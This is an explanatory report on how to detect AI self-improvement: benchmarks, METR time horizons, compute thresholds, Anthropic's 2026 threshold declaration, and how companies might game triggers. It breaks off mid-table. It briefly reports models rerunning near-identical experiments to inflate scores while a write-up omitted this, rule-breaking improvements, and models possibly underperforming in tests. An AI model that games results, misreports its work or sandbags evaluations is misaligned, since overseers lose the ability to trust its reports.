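Benchmarks are easier to run because they have fixed tasks and a scoring rule. For *RE-Bench*, METR built seven machine-learning research problems and had 61 human experts attempt them under the same conditions as AI agents. The experts narrowly beat the best agent when both had eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours in total. A test with a short time limit would therefore have made the agents look closer to human researchers than they were.

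A benchmark can stop being useful because models score near the maximum or because its answers get into their training data. Leaked answers became a problem within months for Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can discover a new training method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test whose target is a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper that introduced the technique and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a method that improved on a strong baseline. Epoch then compared their gains with those in the original paper.

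Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch adjusted for its slower training and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning predicted that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. A company that counted such write-ups as discoveries would overestimate its AI's research ability.

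By the time Epoch finished, newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, so its result shows little about whether it can discover anything. Even so, it did not match the paper's result, which suggests that AI still has trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This is a single task, and Epoch plans to repeat the test with others, each of which will need a discovery that the models haven't seen.

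Another approach is to give AI an open-ended optimization problem. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, each using eight advanced chips for up to eight days. By comparison, OpenAI's test on a similar problem used one chip for less than a day, and Anthropic's internal test had models optimize a small program on ordinary processors. A model may do well in such a short, small test but waste a larger computing budget, or do badly only because it had too little computing power.

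AI's contributions to real research problems avoid some of these limits, but METR (2026) notes that they are hard to compare with the human effort involved. People also report successes more often than failures.

### The time horizon, step by step

METR wanted a scale that would stay useful for longer than a benchmark score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it proposed rating an AI by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

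To estimate an AI's time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Most tasks had about four human attempts, but for 29% METR lacked usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

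An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks its successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable model, and β is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

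For example, if α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. The same model would have a 24% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be only 26 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work unattended. Retrying a task also helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, because attempts at the same task are far from independent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last third, four attempts would solve only about 65% of the tasks, compared with 94% if every attempt were independent and had even odds.

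In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model succeeds at almost every available task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its chance of success falls to one half.

By November, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about one work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra as an example and estimates that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the interval for Mythos Preview covers almost ten months of progress.

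The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with errors in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. Counting the people who failed, whom METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves, which is a problem for a trigger set at a fixed horizon.

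Equal proportional increases in the time horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model could therefore extend its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty may also level off or rise sharply at some lengths among tasks that take months.

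### Judgment is harder to score

In the title of METR's November update on public models, Kinniment and colleagues describe the models' research abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's new design adds open-ended tasks that require judgment and tasks that are estimated to take humans much longer.

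In one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a test is close to the second sense of autonomy, choosing the experiment, so these models seemed much weaker at deciding what to do than at carrying it out.

This difference may come partly from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found most of the recent acceleration. Judgment is harder to train and to test because an expert has to read each result, and experts may disagree.

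Shadow evaluation tests an AI's judgment over a whole project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, without access to its findings. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would for a conference.

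The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. They backtracked poorly from dead ends and misjudged what was good enough to publish. R&D World reports that the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been stricter because they already had their own answers to the questions. But the agents failed at the parts of research that automatically scored benchmarks leave out.

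### Would a two-month horizon be the right place to stop?

The critique of OpenAI's framework discussed earlier proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. This would define "superhuman research scientist" numerically and take the measurement away from the company. Like other level-based triggers, it could also fire before anyone used the model for research.

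"Two months" still needs a definition. METR counts time spent working, and two months of 40-hour weeks come to about 350 hours. If the horizon starts at one work week with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 350 hours around August 2027. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimated in May 2026 that roughly two years remained. That estimate fits better if two months includes every hour of the day, or about 1,460 hours. Using this definition instead of working hours would delay the trigger by more than seven months.

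METR would also need tasks that long, and some longer ones that the models still failed. Fifty two-month tasks with four human attempts each would take about 70,000 hours of work, or 35 working years. The horizon would double twice while people worked on an eight-month task, so METR would have to start well before the trigger was close. It could ask experts to estimate the times instead, but then the halt would depend on estimates that nobody had checked.

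Changing the tasks can also change the result. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimates for 14 models changed somewhat, though most stayed within their earlier intervals. A developer close to the threshold would have good reason to dispute even a small change, so the rule should specify the version of the test in advance.

The biggest problem is that METR's tasks are much neater than real research. They come with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, and they require little background knowledge. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

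OpenAI's figures suggest the gap might be ten to twenty times. Its agents finish just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, while the best public models have a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% reliability, with METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converts scores on a general capabilities index into horizons. If they are roughly right and both horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizon for messy work at OpenAI is about a year and a half behind the METR-style horizon.

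A halt triggered at a two-month horizon could therefore come well before AI could run a real two-month project, yet too late to catch the start of an acceleration. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would double the pace of their research and development when models reached horizons of about six months. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was already close to 2x in October, when the best public models had horizons of about a week. AI can greatly speed up research while people still supply the judgment, so a long horizon is a poor guide to when that speedup begins.

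A company could instead test directly whether AI can write papers that a leading conference would accept. It could run shadow evaluations, in which reviewers don't know which papers came from AI, and halt when they accept half of the AI's papers. Measuring an acceptance rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take around 100 unpublished papers. That would be expensive, but it would measure the ability for which the two-month figure is only a proxy.

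### Models that outsiders have not seen

METR's public chart includes only released models, and not all of them. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and by August 2026 METR had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Companies can use a new model for their own research for months before its release and while METR evaluates it.

The gap between companies' internal and public models may grow. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, only a fifth expected companies to release models capable of AI research to the public. Half expected companies to keep them to themselves, most commonly for competitive advantage. Several also pointed out that a company with limited computing power might gain more by running the model for its own researchers than by selling access to it.

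If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one and horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal horizon is almost 1.8 times as long. A trigger set at a two-month horizon and based on public models would then fire when the company was already using a model with a horizon of about three and a half months. The test therefore has to cover the internal model before the company uses it widely in research.

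METR, an outside evaluator, has already had this kind of access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for a study of catastrophic risks (*Progress Report*, 2026). Even when evaluators have full access, a model may perform worse in a test than in real use. They should therefore compare its scores with its work in the company's own research, and treat a low score as weak evidence if the two disagree.

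## Can computing power stand in for the onset of self-improvement?

A developer can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, but it knows before training begins roughly how much computing power it will use. Several laws use that amount to decide which models to regulate.

Each year, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's AI law and aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Training compute is appealing because it meets these aims fairly well. A large run occupies a big cluster of chips for months, and the developer has to reserve the chips in advance. For this reason, the European Union's duty to notify regulators already applies at the planning stage, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds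 in new regulatory guidelines*.

### The arithmetic and the laws

A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^25 operations.

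An outsider can check this figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The run would take 87 days. If the developer reported a tenth of the true figure, it would have to explain what the cluster was used for during the other 78 days.

This model would be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 that California and New York use. If the developer spent another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the model would pass the states' threshold, because both states count later modifications.

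The computing thresholds in EU, California and New York law trigger safety and reporting duties, but none triggers a pause. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes. California requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties.

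### Faster progress on the same computing power

A compute threshold is based on the size of a training run, which may not change when self-improvement begins. In Anthropic's example, the pace of progress doubles while training compute grows only as fast as in a normal year, so the threshold would be reached on the same day as without the doubling. Something similar seems to have happened in practice, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent speedup.

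A fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability each year, because developers learn to get the same results with less computing power. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent per question, a 725-fold drop.

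This is the price of running finished models, which can fall faster than the compute needed to train them. It also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Roodman and Bye find that the price falls 75-fold per year when a performance level is new but only 4.7-fold per year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge a premium. The rate also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

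*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. One commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives several reasons to think such estimates are too high. Forethought settles on a halving about every six months, or a fourfold reduction per year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match today's 10^26 models in about two years.

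Developers can also shift computing power from training a model to running it. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model's training compute would be below all three legal thresholds.

Developers can also stay below compute thresholds by building on an existing model. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Suppose a company took another developer's openly available model, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and used 1% as much compute to make it a better AI researcher. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would become responsible for the modified model only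 if it used more than a third of the original compute.

New York's original law also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer mentions them.

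### Counting effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under its earlier policies, Anthropic used a fourfold increase in effective compute to decide when a model needed new tests. If effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At twice the normal pace, it takes less than four. Tests would therefore become more frequent as progress sped up, and the time between them would indicate the size of the speedup.

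Only the developer can observe effective compute directly. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company used and for how long, but the quality of its algorithms is among its most valuable secrets. Even the developer has to compare new models with old ones to measure how much the algorithms have improved, so it can't know a model's effective compute before training, as it could with raw computing power. This makes effective compute partly a measure of capability, expressed in units of computing power. It may also miss gains from reinforcement learning or better tools after the main training run.

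Anthropic dropped its sixfold safety buffer in October 2024. It also extended the regular interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). If effective compute grew at twice the normal pace, it would increase ninefold in those six months, so the interval alone would be a weak safeguard.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds weighted logarithms of training compute and inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much when running. This would catch Ansari's example, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and a developer can increase inference compute long after training ends.

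### Lowering the threshold every year

Regulators could instead keep counting ordinary operations and lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Outsiders could check a lowered threshold as easily as a fixed one. The EU's law already requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when necessary, and the text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. California's yearly review can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

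*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as developers use more computing power, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, so a single number cannot do both.

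A threshold that tracked a fixed level of capability would soon reach small models:

| Yearly fall in training compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 6.3 years |
| 4x | 20 months | 5 years |
| 13x | 11 months | 2.7 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The 13x row shows what would happen if training requirements fell as fast as prices do in Epoch AI's estimate. The Commission associates 10^23 operations with models of about one billion parameters, which many organizations can train. *The Closing Window* notes that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

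A more immediate problem is that a schedule set in advance assumes algorithms improve at a steady pace, while the trigger is supposed to detect a change in that pace. If the threshold fell threefold while algorithms improved 27-fold, it would be nine times too high after a year. Regulators could correct the schedule only by measuring algorithmic progress, the difficult task they had hoped to avoid.

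### Compute spent on experiments

California and New York count the operations that go into a particular model, so they leave out experiments on other models, even though developers find better algorithms through such experiments. A company could run a thousand experiments of 10^23 operations each, 10^26 in total, without training a model that either state would regulate.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the first empirical study of how much computing power it takes to develop algorithmic innovations. It estimates the total operations and hardware capacity used to develop innovations found in leading open models. Some took very many operations because researchers had to train large models in the process.

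The amount of experiment compute is still a poor trigger. In the simple model used earlier, nine times as much research labor triples the pace of algorithmic progress even if experiment compute stays the same. Experiment compute would also rise if a company bought more chips, without any help from AI.

The ratio of algorithmic progress to experiment compute would be more useful, since it triples in the first case. A rising ratio could also mean that people had chosen better experiments or found a new method with easy gains, so it would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove self-improvement.

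A developer can tell from its own records which jobs were experiments, but a cloud provider may see only that a customer's chips are busy. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses ways to find undeclared training runs, including whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters. These methods would probably work better for one huge run than for thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary computing.

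### Compute spent running AI researchers

Of these measures, the computing power that runs AI researchers is the most closely tied to the feedback loop, because it supplies the labor that AI adds. It can also grow very quickly, even without new chips. Suppose a company uses 10% of its chips to run AI researchers and 60% to serve customers. If it moves half of the customers' share to running AI researchers, they will have four times as much computing power.

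However, the amount of research done per computing operation can change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count of operations would have missed the remaining 1.8-fold increase, because agents also depend on memory and communication between chips. Cheaper AI adds to the problem. If a company's internal costs fell as fast as public prices, the same research budget would buy 13 times as much work of a given quality after a year.

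Running a model is harder to monitor than training one. Ansari notes that cloud providers can identify training customers because they are large and commit to long jobs, whereas running a model involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them automated. Monitoring those requests also raises privacy concerns. The basic technology for 15 of the 20 oversight mechanisms that Ansari reviews is already in commercial use, but those mechanisms are ready only if whoever runs the model cooperates.

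A developer that runs AI researchers on its own chips could report the total computing power they use. It would still have to decide what counts as research when the same agent both fixes customer products and improves training code.

### Deciding whom to measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter" for models that need closer scrutiny. Regulators could use a similar filter to decide which companies must measure their pace of progress and let outsiders check the results. They could set the threshold low, because a company flagged by mistake would face an inspection instead of a halt.

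For self-improvement, the filter should probably use a company's total computing power rather than its largest training run. The total covers the chips used for training, experiments and running AI researchers, so moving chips between these uses would not change it. Outsiders can also estimate it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its computing spending is growing fourfold per year. Companies that only rent out chips would also exceed the threshold, but they could easily show that they were not developing AI.

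The measurements would have to cover models that a company uses only in-house. New York's law already requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use and, by default, to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. Ansari notes that the EU's law covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but how its duties would apply in practice has not been worked out.

A small company with unusually good algorithms could still escape the filter. California's legislature acknowledged a related risk when it wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Commission can already designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A regulator with a similar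 power over companies could order measurements if a company with few chips were improving its models unusually fast.

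## What happened when Anthropic's threshold was reached in 2026?

Anthropic took from August to November 2026 to decide that it had reached its acceleration threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a substantial cause. It took that long even though it has data that regulators and outside researchers usually lack, such as its computing records and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR saw much of the same data and could not say exactly when Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

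### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August and covered the models the company had on July 15. An updated version of the threshold had taken effect a week before that date. One of the models was Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best public model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

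Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of the report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that Anthropic was also "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was more open about how close the judgment was. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

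The public statement was accurate if the central estimate was right, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe an acceleration factor of either 1.2 or 1.97. A government deciding how urgently to prepare would want to know which. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic also redacted much of what METR later wrote about the company's speedup, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason to withhold details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, since they could help less careful companies do the same, but it is less convincing for the estimate itself, which reveals no methods. Anthropic could have redacted the 1.97 as well, but it let METR publish the figure in November.

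The cause of the speedup was also uncertain. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. The size and cause of the speedup each gave Anthropic a reason to think it had not met the threshold, but both reasons were weakening.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

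On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report. About two weeks later, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests.)

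Anthropic next discussed the threshold in the prospectus for its initial public offering. In the original filing of October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In an amendment on November 2, it conceded that this had already happened. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes another addition from that amendment, in which Anthropic said its internal estimates and its expectations for future models now indicated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

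Three days after that, METR published its assessment of the company's speedup, along with a review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. However, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by July 15.

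On November 6, Cotra went further, comparing the public text with Anthropic's policy and concluding that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

This does not contradict the review, because Cotra was judging the situation in October and the review was about July. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's baseline includes a slow stretch, so the new pace may not also have been twice Anthropic's *fastest* earlier pace.

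In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus a second time and declared the threshold met. Zinner noticed that the company had also deleted the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold."

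Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone following the company's safety publications could have missed the news, because it appeared in a document for prospective shareholders. Companies that sell shares in the United States have to tell buyers about significant risks, which may be why Anthropic made the declaration there. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the company and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

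Investors may not have seen the declaration as bad news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. On that interpretation, reaching the threshold is a milestone in Anthropic's business plan, even though its safety policy treats it as a warning.

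### How both statements can be true

The statements of November 9 and 10 are consistent because Anthropic was assessing one model in the system card and the direction of its research as a whole in the prospectus. The policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" a doubling, so an expectation is enough to meet the threshold.

For example, suppose progress is 1.8 times as fast as normal while researchers use Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic expects it to be 2.3 times as fast once they have the successor already in training. Anthropic has then met the threshold, because it expects progress to become more than twice as fast as normal, even though Mythos 5.2 has not met it.

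This also makes a system card a poor place to look for the answer. The pace of progress is a property of the whole company, and a new model has had little time to affect it by its release day. If Anthropic waited to observe the effect, it could almost always write in the system card that the new model had not met the threshold.

In its declaration, Anthropic cited both forecasts and its "overall rate of progress". But outsiders could not check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic had redacted from METR's assessment. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could take advantage of this by forecasting less progress.

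Acting on a forecast still seems better than waiting, since Anthropic had already missed one acceleration.

### What the declaration led to

Anthropic did not announce a pause on November 10. It wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, was still assessing the underlying data, and would publish further reports.

Anthropic warned investors that, as Claude takes on more of its work, it "may lose visibility" into processes that people could then find difficult to understand and control. The logging and automated searches planned in its policy, which it calls "eyes on everything", are meant to prevent this. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. (These programs pay outsiders who report such flaws.)

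These measures take time to build, so a company that starts on them when it reaches the threshold may finish well into the acceleration.

The policy also calls for outside review of risk reports. METR's review was critical and drew on private data, but it appeared almost twelve weeks after the August report and sixteen weeks after the date the report covered. Brinsa argues that such delays matter more once models help build their successors, because oversight has to happen after the company makes an advance internally and before it discloses it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit but had not done so by mid-August, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

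Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to METR's findings on X. As the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish is one of two people with the final say on its risk assessments. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

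Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report published, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version. Mowshowitz also thought the acceleration should not have surprised anyone, because the companies had been describing it for months. But it did surprise some experts, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

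On November 30, three weeks after the declaration, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. He wrote that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

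Better security and alignment are also the policy's goals at this threshold. But the policy requires a delay only in its two competitive situations, so meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. The delay therefore shows that the company was willing to slow down voluntarily, but it is weak evidence that the threshold worked as a trigger. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, which seemed to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but slow down only with the rest of the industry.

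Anthropic also announced an experiment that acts more directly on the feedback loop. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, so the model cannot help build its successor during that time.

### A line narrower than the error

METR's figure for July was 1.97, 0.03 below the threshold. Its later estimate of 1.9x for the year to October had a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, more than forty times as wide as that gap. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would have let more people examine it, but probably would not have settled whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

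Suppose the July estimate of 1.97x was as uncertain as the October one, with errors equally likely to make it too high or too low by the same factor. By a rough calculation, there was then about a 46% chance that the true pace was above 2x. If METR had estimated 2.03x instead, the chance would have been about 54%. The danger would have been almost the same, but a rule that compared the best estimate with 2x would have produced the opposite result.

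How much certainty a rule demands therefore matters more than the last decimal place. With the same error, a threshold of 2x can take effect at very different readings:

| Rule | Estimate at which it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Act unless 95% sure that the pace is below 2x | 1.5x |
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2x | 2x |
| Act only when 95% sure that the pace is above 2x | 2.6x |

If the pace of progress doubled every year, the estimate would take about nine months to rise from 1.5x to 2.6x. Under the cautious rule in the first row, Anthropic would have had to act on its private estimate in August at the latest. Under the rule in the last row, even METR's October estimate would not have required action. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which rule applies, because "observe or expect" sets no level of confidence.

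Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, and it deserves credit for not waiting for conclusive evidence. But the declaration mainly committed the company to protections and reports that it could work on while development continued. If it had required Anthropic to stop training a week before offering investors about $60 billion in shares, the company would have had a strong incentive to argue that the threshold had not been met because 1.97 is less than 2.

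## How can a trigger be gamed, and who should decide that it has fired?

When a measurement has consequences people want to avoid, they start to manage the measurement. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. For example, a hospital that has to see patients within four hours of arrival can meet the target by keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside. The recorded waiting time then no longer shows how quickly sick people get help, even though nobody has falsified a record.

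A trigger that stopped training would give an AI company a much stronger reason to do this than the hospital has, and the company usually makes the measurement itself.

### Gaming a trigger without lying

The baseline is probably the easiest thing to adjust. Suppose a company's effective compute grows 200-fold in a year. That is 1.5 times the normal pace if the baseline is average growth from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated in its 2024 policy at about 35-fold per year. It is 2.4 times the normal pace if the baseline is the ninefold year in Anthropic's current example. The company could defend either baseline, but a 2x trigger would fire only with the second.

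A company can also split a capability across several systems. One model might choose the experiments, another write the code and a third judge the results. None of them could replace a researcher on its own, so separate tests would miss what they can do together. In February 2026, Anthropic defined its threshold by what "a model" could do. In April, it changed this to whether its "models" could replace its research staff, which also covers models working together.

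A company also has some choice in how it explains a speedup. Anthropic's threshold excludes speedups from some causes, including "general productivity". But if a researcher runs twice as many experiments because an AI agent writes the code, the company could count that gain as either general productivity or automation.

Late or weak tests can have the same effect. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought this posed minimal risk, but a model that solves a task on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

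The reporting schedule leaves room for delay too. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If it crossed a threshold the day after that date, the first regular report to cover the crossing could be seven months away. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but it makes that determination itself.

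### Rewriting the threshold as it gets closer

Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in 2024 and has reworded it four times since.

| Version | Threshold | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None, only a guess that a model whose theft would greatly help a malicious AI program would need much stronger protection | Too early to define | |
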